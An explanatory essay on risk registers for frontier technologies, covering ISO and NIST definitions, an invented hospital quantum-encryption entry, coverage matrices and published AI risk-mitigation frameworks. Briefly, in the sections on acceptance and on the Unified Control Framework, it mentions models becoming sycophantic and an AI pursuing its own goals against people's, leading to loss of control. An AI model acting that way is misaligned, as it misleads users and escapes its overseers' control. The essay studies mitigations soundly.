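# Risk registers for frontier technologies: matching each risk to a mitigation, and why it is hard

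## What a risk register is and what it assumes

A risk register is a record of the risks an organisation has identified and what it plans to do about them. It is usually a table in which each row, or entry, describes one risk and gives its likelihood, its severity, an action to reduce it and the name of whoever is responsible for it. Companies, hospitals and government departments keep registers in anything from a spreadsheet with a dozen rows to software that combines the registers of many offices.

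The official definitions require less than this. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes two of them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a register as a "record of information about identified risks". The US Office of Management and Budget, which issues rules to federal agencies, defines it as a repository of what people have understood about risks over time. Neither definition requires a register to contain remedies, though the Office adds that a typical one lists mitigation strategies.

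A more ambitious idea is that every risk in the register should have its own mitigation, and that mitigations for a new technology, such as advanced AI or quantum computing, should be specific to that technology. Whether this can work depends partly on what the column headings mean.

### The vocabulary

"Risk" has no single agreed meaning. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. NIST's specimen register accordingly includes a "positive risk", a move of personnel systems to the cloud that might save money. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, thought it unrealistic to expect a unified set of definitions and offered seven for risk alone, beginning with the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence. Safety engineers use a narrower sense. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier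 AI Risk Management*, explain that the ISO guide for safety standards defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. They give that guide priority for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) because the first aim there is to protect life and physical integrity. This narrower sense is also the one that fits a register of dangers.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital group sends patient records between its sites over encrypted links. A quantum computer uses quantum-mechanical effects to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer can, and a large enough one could break the kind of encryption that many such links rely on. An attacker can copy the encrypted traffic today, store it, and decrypt it years later, once such a computer exists.

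ISO's current vocabulary, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints unchanged, separates three things that people conflate in ordinary speech. The *risk source* is whatever can give rise to the risk, alone or in combination. For the hospital group, it is the future quantum computer combined with the stored copies. The *event* is a change in circumstances, in this case the attacker decrypting the records. The *consequence* is what the event does to something the organisation cares about. Here, patients' diagnoses become public and some patients face blackmail. ISO allows that an event can itself be a risk source, so the same occurrence can have different labels for different parties. The decryption is an event for the hospital group but a risk source for a patient whose employer buys the file.

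The same vocabulary defines a *risk owner* as a person or entity with both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. Someone who is accountable for a risk but cannot spend any money on it does not qualify. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after treatment, and ISO adds that it can include risk nobody has identified.

Aven and colleagues define *mitigation* as a process of actions to reduce risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk. Standards often use the term "control" instead, which ISO defines as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", with a note that controls do not always have the intended effect. A measure that has no effect can therefore still be a control under ISO's definition, but it is not a mitigation as Saeri and colleagues word theirs. Until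 someone checks that the entries in a register's mitigation column reduce risk, their owners can only hope that they are mitigations in this sense.

### Mitigating, accepting and transferring

ISO calls anything an organisation does with a risk "treatment", and lists seven options. An organisation can avoid the activity that creates the risk, take on more risk to pursue an opportunity, remove the risk source, change the likelihood, change the consequences, share the risk with another party, or knowingly keep it. ISO notes that people sometimes use "mitigation" for any treatment of a negative risk. That usage obscures the fact that some treatments leave the danger unchanged.

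NIST's scheme cuts the options for negative risks down to four (accept, transfer, mitigate, avoid), and its specimen register shows three of them at work:

- A thief may take a computer from the reception area. The organisation accepts this, at a cost of nothing.
- A natural disaster may cut the communications circuits. The organisation transfers this risk by buying $125,000 of business continuity insurance.
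- An employee may leave a portable workstation full of digital designs in a taxi. The organisation mitigates this with disk encryption, remote tracking and backups, for $275,000.

The insurance shifts part of the financial loss to the insurer, but it doesn't make the disaster less likely or the outage shorter, and Quinn and colleagues point out that nobody can transfer a loss of customers' trust. Encryption and backups do reduce the harm from losing the workstation. Ziosi and colleagues don't count transfer or acceptance as mitigation, because neither reduces harm. This matters for a register meant to give a mitigation for each risk, because an entry with "accept" in the response column is complete as a record but contains no mitigation.

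Acceptance can also be legitimate after mitigation, when the owner has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable or worth spending more to reduce. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), gives an example from frontier AI. A developer trains a model on human ratings to discourage harmful answers. Some harmful answers still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. The first round of training may also have made the model more sycophantic (readier to tell users what they want to hear), and the risk owner may choose to accept that side effect.

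### Where the register fits in the ISO 31000 process

The best-known general account of risk management is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), which gives guidelines for organisations of any kind. ISO confirmed this edition in 2023 and now has a successor in committee draft. The process starts by setting the scope, context and criteria, then moves through risk identification, analysis and evaluation to risk treatment. Communication, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout. Ziosi and colleagues call the first stage "planning" and, in keeping with their narrower focus, the last "mitigation".

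A register is formally a piece of record-keeping, but the organisation fills in its columns as it moves through the stages. During planning, the hospital group decides what it wants to protect and how much risk it will tolerate. These decisions don't go into the register, though every column depends on them. During identification, the group describes the risk, and Quinn and colleagues insist that the description be a full scenario. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse, but an entry could describe a hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre, ruins the file servers and interrupts business.

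In the analysis step, the organisation then adds a likelihood and a severity to each entry. During evaluation, it compares these with the criteria from the planning stage to decide whether the risk is acceptable as it stands, and ranks the entries by priority. During treatment, it adds the mitigation, its cost and its owner. It then re-estimates likelihood and severity with the mitigation in place and records the residual risk, which becomes the starting point for the next round. ISO intends the process to be iterative, and a register shows its state at a single moment.

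### A frontier technology and a complete entry

Governments and institutions use "frontier technology" in different ways. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* backs six: advanced connectivity, AI, cyber security, engineering biology, quantum technologies and semiconductors. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* lists adverse outcomes of AI separately from adverse outcomes of frontier technologies, so its use of the term excludes AI. The UK chose its six for their promise of growth and strategic advantage, which is of little use to someone compiling a risk register, who needs a definition based on how much is known about a technology. Here, a frontier technology is one still developing so fast that its uses and harms are not yet well known. Examples are advanced AI, engineered biology (living things redesigned for a purpose), quantum computing, and engineered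 nanomaterials, whose useful properties come from structures a few billionths of a metre across.

Quantum computing has the simplest entry of the four because a candidate mitigation already exists. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks* (2026) recommends early investment in quantum-resistant cryptography, meaning encryption designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The entry below applies that advice to the hospital group, which is invented, as are all the figures. The columns follow NIST's template but split the description into source, event and consequence, and add residual risk and a review date.

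| Field | The hospital entry |
|---|---|
| ID | Q1 |
| Priority | 2 |
| Category | Quantum computing |
| Risk source | A quantum computer able to break the encryption on the links between sites, combined with stored copies of the traffic |
| Event | An attacker decrypts patient records |
| Consequence | Diagnoses become public; some patients face blackmail or discrimination; the group pays fines |
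| Likelihood | 0.3 over ten years |
| Severity | 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Exposure | 0.24 (likelihood times severity) |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Mitigation | Move the links to quantum-resistant cryptography, beginning with those that carry the records that must stay secret longest |
| Cost | $2 million |
| Owner | Head of information security |
| Residual risk | Likelihood 0.1, severity 0.5, exposure 0.05 |
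| Status | Open |
| Next review | In twelve months |

The likelihood is given for a ten-year period because a probability without a time frame means little, and because Quinn and colleagues recommend using the same time frame for every entry in a register. In a real register, the owner field would contain a person's name. NIST's example also lists a backup person for its ransomware entry.

The residual risk is lower than the original risk but not zero, because new encryption protects only what the hospital group sends after the change. An attacker who starts copying traffic after that will get nothing usable, which lowers the likelihood, but one who already holds copies can still decrypt them. The severity also falls, since those copies contain only old records. Multiplying the new likelihood by the new severity gives 0.05, about a fifth of the original exposure. Scores like these involve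 a good deal of guesswork, and the reasoning behind them would not fit in a table. Quinn and colleagues suggest keeping that reasoning in a separate "risk detail record", linked to the entry, so that the register remains a summary.

### Why registers appeal

Registers are attractive largely because they let people compare very different risks. Because every entry has the same columns, a director with a fixed budget can compare the hospital entry with one about a faulty diagnostic AI, or a leak from the pathology laboratory, and ask where the next million would do most good. Quinn and colleagues describe this process in a large organisation. Each system or office keeps its own register, staff convert the entries to common categories and scales, and senior managers receive a short, ranked list of the risks that matter most to the whole enterprise. People who can't follow the details of network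 encryption can still take part in the decision.

A register also has an owner column, which names the person responsible for each risk. Without it, the technical staff, the lawyers and the board might each assume that someone else is handling the threat to the hospital group's records. Naming the head of information security as the owner gives that person a task, a budget and a deadline.

ISO 31000 cannot be used for certification, but it does offer guidance for audit programmes, and a register gives an auditor something definite to test. The hospital entry commits the group to new encryption on particular links, and an auditor can check a year later whether it is running. If the harm occurs, an inquiry can use the register to establish what the group knew, when it knew it and who was responsible.

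These attractions are greatest where there is strong pressure to proceed. The UK government's *Industrial strategy digital and technologies sector plan* admits that the new sciences "carry risk" only a few lines before it declares "Now is no time for caution". A minister or chief executive who thinks this way will not stop the work, but can hardly be seen to ignore the danger. A register that gives every danger its own remedy lets them continue in good conscience. Some critics regard the exercise as a ritual, but even as a ritual it needs some reasoning behind it to be respectable.

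### The case for one-to-one pairing

No standard states that reasoning in full, so the argument below reconstructs what someone would have to believe to rely on a register that pairs each risk from a frontier technology with a mitigation suited to it. Its conclusion is that an organisation that completes such a register and acts on it reduces its risk from the technology to a level it knows and has agreed to bear. The argument needs six premises.

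1. **Risks divide into entries, and each entry links to a mitigation.** Someone can draw a boundary around "an attacker decrypts patient records", tell it apart from neighbouring risks such as a stolen password, and point to the action that answers it.

2. **People can fit mitigations to the technology.** Staff training and locked server rooms are good practice everywhere, and they would leave the hospital entry almost untouched. Quantum-resistant cryptography acts on the specific weakness that a quantum computer would exploit. The premise is that something equally specific exists, or that someone can devise it, for each risk from each frontier technology, and that people can adjust it to the use and the setting.

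3. **People can estimate what a mitigation achieves.** The fall from 0.24 to 0.05 need not be exact. It has to be accurate enough to tell a mitigation that works from one that does not, and to show whether the remaining risk is within the limit that the organisation set for itself.

4. **Owners can handle entries separately.** The head of information security can change the encryption without first finding out what every other owner is doing. No mitigation makes another entry worse, and no single fault disables several mitigations together. The organisation can therefore find its total residual risk by adding up the entries.

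5. **The list is complete and stays current.** Every risk that matters has an entry, and the entries change as quickly as the technology does. If a laboratory announces a much larger quantum computer next spring, the likelihood in the hospital entry changes then, even though the next review is months away.

6. **An entry leads to action.** The head of information security reads the entry, obtains the $2 million and replaces the encryption. Without the entry, the group would have done this later, or less well, or not at all.

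## How existing frameworks link risks to mitigations

The first premise in the case for pairing is that people can divide a technology's risks into entries and link each entry to a mitigation. Governments, companies and researchers have tried both, mostly for AI. Their results depend a good deal on what they counted as a link.

Risks more often have several mitigations than one. A laboratory that works with one dangerous virus, for example, may vaccinate its staff, test them every week and stock the drug that treats the infection. This is a one-to-many link, because all three measures address the same risk and are not much use against anything else. The layout of a register suggests a one-to-one link, with a different action for each risk, because each row has a single cell for the mitigation. Very specific remedies do sometimes work this way.

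In most organisations, one mitigation also addresses several risks. Backups help against ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays), fire, and an employee who deletes the wrong folder, and each of those risks has other mitigations too, so the links are many-to-many. This makes the effect of a budget cut harder to see. A director who cancels the backups weakens protection against several risks and has to check several rows of the register to find the whole loss. If every link were one-to-one, cancelling a mitigation would remove protection against only one risk, which the director could find in a single row.

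### A small coverage matrix

A coverage matrix is a table that shows many-to-many links between risks and mitigations. Each row is a risk, each column is a mitigation, and a mark means the mitigation acts on the risk. The matrix below covers the invented hospital group's quantum entry and three other risks.

| | Quantum-resistant encryption | Two-factor login | Codes in place of names | Phishing training | IT incident team | Mitigations per risk |
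|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker decrypts copied traffic with a quantum computer | ● | | ● | | ● | 3 |
| Intruder logs in with a stolen password and copies records | | ● | ● | ● | ● | 4 |
| Diagnostic AI misses tumours on scans from a new machine | | | | | ● | 1 |
| Nanoparticle coating on an implant sheds particles into tissue | | | | | | 0 |
| Risks per mitigation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

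Two-factor login requires a code from the user's phone as well as a password. Phishing training teaches staff to spot messages that try to trick them into giving away a password. "Codes in place of names" means the group sends and stores records under numbers and keeps the list of names elsewhere, so a thief who gets the diagnoses doesn't know whose they are. When something goes wrong, the incident team cuts off an intruder, warns patients whose records have leaked, or switches off a faulty AI.

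The implant row is empty. An empty row can mean that nobody has devised a mitigation, that one exists but the group has not adopted it, or that whoever filled in the table forgot to mark it. The group can't tell which from the table alone, but it can see which risk to ask about.

The diagnostic AI's row has one mark, so the AI depends on a single mitigation. That mitigation is weak because the incident team can switch the AI off only after somebody notices that it has been missing tumours. Nothing in the row makes a missed tumour less likely. A reviewer who checked only for empty rows would not catch this problem.

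The incident team addresses more risks than any other mitigation in the table. That probably makes it good value, but losing it would also do the most damage. If its staff resigned, two risks would each lose a layer of protection, and the AI risk would have none left.

The totals don't measure how well each risk is mitigated. The stolen password has four mitigations, but phishing training may reduce the risk far less than two-factor login, and the matrix marks both the same way. A matrix is therefore more useful for finding missing protection than for confirming that existing protection is adequate.

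Adding up the rows gives the same number of marks as adding up the columns, here eight. So the number of mitigations times the average number of risks per mitigation (5 × 1.6) equals the number of risks times the average number of mitigations per risk (4 × 2). Anyone who knows how many risks and mitigations there are can therefore work out one average from the other, which helps when a framework's designers publish only one.

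### Where one entry ends and the next begins

All these numbers depend on how whoever wrote the register chose to divide the risks into rows. The quantum entry has three mitigations, but two of them, the new encryption and the use of codes in place of names, protect only what the group sends after the change. If the group split the entry into traffic copied before the change and traffic copied after it, the later traffic would keep all three mitigations, while the earlier traffic would have only the incident team. The register would then show a risk with a single mitigation where the original entry had looked well covered, although nothing in the hospital would have changed.

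Merging has the opposite effect. If the group combines its first two rows into "patient records leak", the new row has a mark in all five columns and looks like the safest in the table, even though quantum-resistant encryption doesn't stop someone with a stolen password and two-factor login doesn't prevent decryption. Combining the last two rows into "harm from new medical technology" is worse, because the new row gets the incident team's mark, which hides the gap. Merging columns can also mislead. If an owner lists two-factor login and phishing training together as "login security", the password risk goes from four mitigations to three.

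A workable rule is to split an entry when a mitigation acts on only part of it, and to merge entries that have the same marks and the same owner. The first premise was that people divide up the risks and then look for mitigations, but under this rule they need to know the mitigations before they can tell where the boundaries belong. This is a small obstacle for an old technology, but the mitigations for a frontier technology may not exist yet, so the first boundaries will be provisional and the owners will have to redraw them as mitigations appear.

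### Two surveys of global risks

The coarsest published mappings cover the whole world. For its 2026 report, the World Economic Forum asked respondents which of nine approaches had the most potential to drive action on each of 33 global risks over the next ten years, allowing up to three choices per risk. The approaches were financial instruments such as insurance, national and local regulations, treaties among a few countries, global treaties, development assistance, corporate strategies, research and development, public awareness and education, and engagement among many kinds of stakeholder.

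The World Economic Forum reports that research and development is among the best ways to address "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", an entry that includes quantum computing but excludes AI. It addresses AI less directly, recommending public awareness and education partly to rebuild trust and partly because they help against the risks most closely associated with AI, including misinformation and cyber insecurity.

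The World Economic Forum's grid of 33 risks and nine approaches has 297 cells, all filled with opinion. The Forum counted how often people picked each approach for its "potential for driving action", which is not the same as reducing a risk. Of the 1,302 people whose responses the Forum used, 738 answered this question for at least one risk, and each could answer only about risks they had already scored 6 or 7 out of 7 for severity over ten years. In the Forum's ten-year severity ranking, AI is 5th and frontier technologies are 25th, up from 30th and 33rd (last) in the two-year ranking. The results for frontier technologies therefore probably come from a smaller group of people who are unusually worried about them.

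An even bigger difficulty for anyone filling in a register is that the entries are so broad. The head of information security at the hospital group can't do much with "research and development". The Forum's advice on quantum computing is far more varied than its grid. Besides quantum-resistant cryptography, the Forum recommends that ordinary organisations make someone in their governance structure responsible for the risk. It suggests that governments write national quantum strategies. It also wants the leading quantum powers to discuss a ban on mass decryption, and perhaps a non-proliferation treaty under which they could verify one another's compliance. A hospital's encryption project and a treaty belong in different columns, and they address different risks that the grid puts in the same row.

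The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* (2024) uses a still wider entry, "AI and frontier tech". More than 1,100 respondents in 136 countries ranked it 17th of 28 risks for importance. UN staff had arrived at those 28 by reviewing more than 40 earlier reports and assessing over 100 risks case by case, so many risks had been merged before the survey began. If the Forum's respondents are right that frontier technologies call above all for research, and its commentary is right that AI calls for public education, then the UN's single entry needs both, but it doesn't show which technology needs which.

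The UN also asked how well international institutions identify, reduce and mitigate each risk. AI and frontier technologies scored 4.2 for identification, 4.0 for reduction and 4.1 for mitigation, against averages of 4.7, 4.1 and 4.1 across all 28 risks. Respondents thought that institutions were worse than average at identifying these risks, but about average at reducing and mitigating them. The wide entry at least reflects this difficulty, since people who can't yet tell the separate risks apart have no basis for separate rows.

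The United Nations found overwhelming support for joint action between governments and for coalitions of many stakeholders. These remedies may well be right, but they suit almost every risk, so they don't help anyone choose a mitigation for a particular one. The UN and the Forum want to set priorities for international cooperation. Broad entries and popular opinion are a reasonable basis for that, but a poor one for a register whose owners have to act.

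### Fifty risks and forty-two controls

*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) offers a much finer mapping for businesses that develop or use AI. It links 50 risk scenarios, grouped into 15 types, to 42 controls. All three authors work at Credo AI, which makes software for AI governance.

The way those controls were developed comes close to testing the first premise. The team started by writing at least one specific control for each risk and ended up with more than 100. It then found that many of them were the same few activities under different names, chiefly documentation, testing and monitoring. So it gave up on separate controls for each risk, merged the list into 41 controls, and used many-to-many links between risks and controls instead.

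The 41 controls each act on between one and eight of the 50 risk scenarios, with an average of 4.1. That makes about 168 links, or between three and four controls per risk. A full grid would have 2,050 cells, so about one in twelve is marked. This is sparse enough to be informative, because a company worried about one scenario can see that most of the controls have little to do with it.

Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, is one of the most widely linked controls, connected to eight risks. Other controls linked to many risks are monitoring how people use a system, giving users a way to complain and appeal, and setting a safety framework for frontier AI. The published entry for "lack of training data transparency" lists only one related control, a documentation framework, but that control is also linked to "opaque system architecture" and to the risk that users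 rely on a system too much or too little.

Three scenarios under "harmful content" (toxic, sexually abusive and violent material) have identical sets of controls, which makes them candidates for merging under the rule suggested earlier. Eisenberg and colleagues keep them separate and note that implementation details differ. Keeping them separate seems sensible. A company that finds child sexual abuse material in its chatbot's output has to call the police, so it needs a different process from a company that finds racist abuse, even if both follow a control with the same title.

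The team wanted its scenarios to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every risk would fit in exactly one, but at least two overlap. One scenario, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", includes weapons development and cyber-offence. Another, under malicious use, is "cyberattacks, weapon development, and mass harm". A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software fits both. In ISO's terms, the first scenario describes a risk source and the second an event that follows from it, and each has its own row in the framework. Someone compiling a register could keep both rows, but would have to remember that they are two stages of one danger before adding up the exposures.

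The team found its missing control by comparing its library with the Colorado AI Act, a state law on high-risk AI systems. An empty row in the matrix could not have revealed the gap, because the team had started with at least one control for every risk. The library matched 13 of the Act's 14 requirements. The remaining one obliges a business that deploys a high-risk system to disclose any algorithmic discrimination it discovers. The library already had controls for testing a model's fairness and monitoring it afterwards. It also had controls for incidents involving harmful content and privacy breaches, but none for incidents in general, so the team added one as its 42nd control. A risk with several controls can therefore still lack one it needs, and comparing the library with a list compiled by someone else seems a better way to find such gaps than counting the controls for each risk.

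The 168 links warrant caution. Each one rests on an assumption, made without reference to any particular use of AI, that the control generally reduces the risk by more than a negligible amount. Eisenberg and colleagues did not measure risk reduction, which they call a critical limitation. They checked the framework by interviewing six people and then seven, mostly colleagues, and used the AI model Claude to help look for inconsistencies. They have published only part of the mapping, so outsiders can't check every link. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which promotes a complementary system for checking who has authority over decisions, praises the mapping but points out that a company may have a correctly mapped control that nobody enforces.

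Still, a finer mapping can link a specific danger to a mitigation that addresses it, which the global surveys cannot do. The World Economic Forum calls the possible loss of human control over AI systems the ultimate threat to societies, but treats it under the same entry as unemployment and misinformation. The remedies it recommends are mostly retraining, social protection and education, with minimum safety standards at the end. The Unified Control Framework has a separate scenario for an AI that pursues its own goals against those of people. It links this scenario to a control that calls for a system to validate the AI's alignment, meaning that the AI does what its developers and users intend. This check addresses the danger of losing control, which retraining workers does not, though it is unclear whether anyone can carry out the check reliably.

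### Copyrighted books in two frameworks

Even among fine-grained frameworks, the mitigation depends on how the compilers worded the risk. Suppose a developer trains a model on copyrighted books without permission.

In the Unified Control Framework this could come under "lack of training data transparency", which gives legal challenges over copyrighted material as an example. The remedy there is documentation. The developer records where its data came from, how the system is built and what its parts do. (The case could also come under "corporate liability", which mentions infringement of intellectual property, so the overlap turns up again.)

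Google's *SAIF Risk Map* charts security risks in AI systems, showing where each risk enters, where it can be detected and where a developer can mitigate it. For example, the risk of "unauthorized training data" enters when the developer fails to filter the data. It can be detected during filtering and testing, or later, when the finished model draws inferences from data it should not have had. Developers can mitigate the risk by selecting and filtering data carefully and by evaluating the model during training to catch problems the filters missed.

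One framework leads the developer to record which books it used, and the other leads it to remove them. Good records would help the developer answer a court or a worried customer, and might encourage better habits, but the books would still be in the model. Both remedies are reasonable, but they address different risks, since a developer may not know what is in its data or may have data that should not be there. A company that copies a mitigation from a published framework into its own register should therefore also copy the definition of the risk, because the mitigation may not fit a slightly different problem.

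### What 13 documents and 831 mitigations have in common

The broadest study of this field is the evidence scan by Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They extracted 831 mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents, dated 2023 to 2025, that proposed structured lists of mitigations for AI. They also recorded whether each document linked its mitigations to risks.

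Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link risks to mitigations. They include the Unified Control Framework, NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024). NIST's profile is the largest of the 13, with 203 mitigations. The catalogue has 83, and Saeri and colleagues single it out as promising because it links measures to the sources of risk. This is useful in practice because a risk's owner can often act on its source, such as a poorly filtered dataset, while the harm may occur somewhere the owner doesn't control.

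Two documents linked risks to mitigations implicitly, by naming a risk inside the mitigation. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) lists "Model Evaluation of Dangerous Capabilities", from which a reader can guess the risk. The other is a survey of experts on good safety practice. The remaining four documents had no links: the *International AI Safety Report* for 2025, a proposed risk management framework for frontier AI, a paper on the pitfalls of evidence-based AI policy, and California's Senate Bill 1047.

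The picture is better if we count mitigations instead of documents, since the seven documents with explicit links supply 539 of the 831 mitigations, just under two-thirds. The two with implicit links supply 221, and the four with none supply 71. Even so, Saeri and colleagues found that many of the mitigations did not specify which risks they were for, which makes them harder to choose, carry out and evaluate. In an example from the July 2025 version of the scan, an organisation worried about misinformation needs different measures from one worried that a model has dangerous capabilities, so a list of mitigations without links to risks is little help to either.

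The team tried sorting the 831 mitigations by risk, by stage of risk management, by stage in a system's life, by who acts, and by whether a measure works on the model or on people. It settled on a mixture of the life-cycle and people-or-model schemes because that fit the largest share of the mitigations. One aim was to group measures that similar people would carry out in similar ways, and sorting by risk works against that. Red teaming would have to appear in many groups, and a measure with no stated risk would not fit in any. After three rounds of revision, the team had four categories and 23 subcategories.

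| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32) |
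| Unclassified | 16 | |

The two largest subcategories, testing and risk management, account for 30% of everything the team collected, and both consist largely of ways to find out about risks. Under Saeri and colleagues' definition, a test is a mitigation only if somebody fixes what it finds. This also applies to red teaming, which has so many links in the Unified Control Framework because looking for faults is useful nearly everywhere. A register could therefore list red teaming for every risk without including a plan to fix the faults it finds.

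The columns are as hard to define as the rows. "Red teaming" covers many methods, aimed at many different threats, with little agreement on who should do it. "Risk management" is vaguer still. In the expert survey, 26% of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice. Two marks in the same column may therefore stand for quite different work. Some of the unclassified measures, such as "safety culture" and "avoiding hype", are hard to express as a discrete action with an owner and a deadline. The AI assistants the team tried in 2025 sometimes merged, invented or omitted mitigations, so people had to check everything by hand.

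Only nine of the 831 measures concern model alignment, and they come from five of the documents. This leaves few alignment measures to draw on for a register that lists loss of control as a serious risk. The team warns that how often a measure appears does not show how important it is or how widely organisations have adopted it. The counts also depend on the categories the team chose, and it did not assess whether any of the measures work.

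### The missing map

Saeri and colleagues call mapping mitigations to the risks they address "a critical next step". Four months after the December 2025 version of their scan, the same group released the AI Risk Navigator, a tool that might have provided this mapping. The website combines the group's datasets under seven domains of risk and 24 subdomains (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026, *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*). A visitor who picks "false or misleading information" sees the academic literature on that risk, the recorded incidents and the relevant governance documents on one page.

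The Navigator did not include a systematic mapping between risks and mitigations. Michaels and colleagues describe their approach as "co-location rather than synthesis" and leave readers to draw the connections themselves, though they say they are exploring such a mapping for later. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* describes the database of 831 mitigations as linking each one to its source document and its place in the classification. A later guide from the Initiative lists mitigations among the things that the Navigator connects, but still calls the tool a prototype and does not mention a finished mapping.

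One likely reason the work is slow is that the number of decisions grows quickly with the level of detail. Matching the 24 subdomains of risk to the 23 subcategories of mitigation would take 552 decisions, which a small team could make in a few weeks. Many of the answers would be too coarse to guide an owner, though, because testing and auditing has some bearing on nearly every risk. Matching the 24 subdomains to all 831 mitigations would take almost 20,000 decisions, and matching the thousands of individual risks on the group's list to the 831 would take millions. A matching detailed enough to guide an owner would therefore be too large to finish by hand.

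Compilers can avoid this by narrowing the subject. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a report limited to public chatbots, which Stanley and Lettie (2024) wrote for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. They drew their list of risks from 135 real incidents and linked those risks to mitigations they found in a review. An organisation that runs a chatbot can go through a list of that size and check whether each link holds for its own system. The hospital group could do the same for its diagnostic AI, and would first want to add a doctor who rechecks the scans the AI has cleared.

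## Fitting a mitigation to a particular technology

Having a doctor recheck the scans that a diagnostic AI has cleared is a good mitigation for that AI in that hospital, but it is useless against a virus or a nanoparticle. The second premise in the case for pairing requires an equally good fit for every risk from every frontier technology. Computer security is a sensible place to start testing this premise, because people in that field have long fitted general mitigations to particular systems and written down how they do it.

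### Tailoring a general list

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) provides three sets of controls, called baselines, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An organisation rates each system for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. The hypothetical hospital group would rate its patient records high for confidentiality, so it would start from the high baseline even if it could manage for a day without them.

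Tailoring means choosing and adjusting controls to suit a particular technology, use and setting. The group would begin by dropping controls that don't apply, such as wireless network rules for a machine with no wireless connection. NIST calls this scoping. Scoping also covers dropping controls that would endanger people. Locking an emergency department computer after a few idle minutes protects the records, but it could delay a doctor whose patient is dying. If the group removes the lock, it needs a compensating control, which is a substitute that gives comparable protection. One of NIST's examples is extra physical security in place of a device lock.

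The group then sets the parameters that many controls leave to each organisation, such as how long a screen can sit idle before it locks. Finally, the group adds controls that the baseline lacks. NIST's baselines don't account for insiders who steal data, or for "advanced persistent threats" (skilled and patient attackers, often working for a state). Such attackers may copy encrypted traffic today in order to read it in ten years. An organisation that faces either threat will probably need more controls.

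NIST requires organisations to account for every control in the baseline, and to record a reason and get an official's approval for each one they remove. Few risk registers have a column for mitigations that the owner considered and rejected, though one would be useful to whoever takes over the entry.

NIST's catalogue has a general control on cryptographic protection, which belongs to all three baselines. Each organisation fills in the type of cryptography it will use, so the quantum-resistant cryptography in the hospital entry is a parameter value within this control. The hospital group would only need to replace the value it had written there. That change matters a great deal, because the old value would leave the records readable, but the control itself is one that banks and tax offices also have.

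### Overlays for AI

When many organisations face the same tailoring problem, one body can solve it for all of them and publish the result as an overlay. In January, NIST (2026) set out its plans for AI overlays in an annotated outline, proposing one volume on method and four on particular kinds of work: using predictive AI, using generative AI, developing AI, and using AI agents, which take actions on their own. To build each overlay, NIST maps its catalogue of known attacks on AI to its general controls, identifies which of these controls an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have, and tailors the selection to the use.

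The outline gives 11 sample controls, and fitting them to AI mostly meant explaining how they apply. NIST adds explanation to all 11, suggests a parameter value for one (scanning for vulnerabilities), and changes the wording of none. For example, "least privilege" is the old rule that people and programs should have only the access they need, and NIST explains that for predictive AI it also applies to models and to the pipelines that feed them data. The finished overlays may include new controls, since NIST describes the list as incomplete and asks whether AI needs controls that its catalogue lacks.

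NIST could write those explanations because it had decided beforehand how the AI would be used. The predictive overlay covers two workflows, forecasting when machines will need repair and screening job applicants. The overlays also cover only security. They could help the hospital group stop someone from tampering with its diagnostic AI, but they would do little if the AI missed tumours on scans from a new machine without any tampering.

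Tailoring also takes time. NIST planned to release the first two volumes as drafts by the middle of 2026 and finish the series in 2027. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, shows that the project was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. The newest overlay document on the page was still the January outline.

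### Why safe design comes first

When several mitigations are possible, engineers usually choose among them using the order of priority in Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2014) wrote for people who draft safety standards. The guide puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For example, a hospital laboratory that uses a toxic solvent could switch to a harmless one, which is safe design. If no harmless solvent works, it could install a hood that draws off the fumes. A warning label on the bottle comes last.

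The ranking reflects how much each measure depends on what people do later. A harmless solvent stays harmless even when a new technician is working a busy night. A hood can break down, or someone can prop it open because it gets in the way, and a label protects only those who read and follow it. Machinery makers follow the same order. IDEC's *Requirements for guards*, a manufacturer's summary, reserves noise suppressors and forced ventilation for hazards that safe design has not adequately reduced.

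To follow the ranking, a designer has to know what the product is for. Under Guide 51, designers identify the intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. That definition covers the technician who props open the hood, but it fits less well with an opponent who studies the hood to find a way round it.

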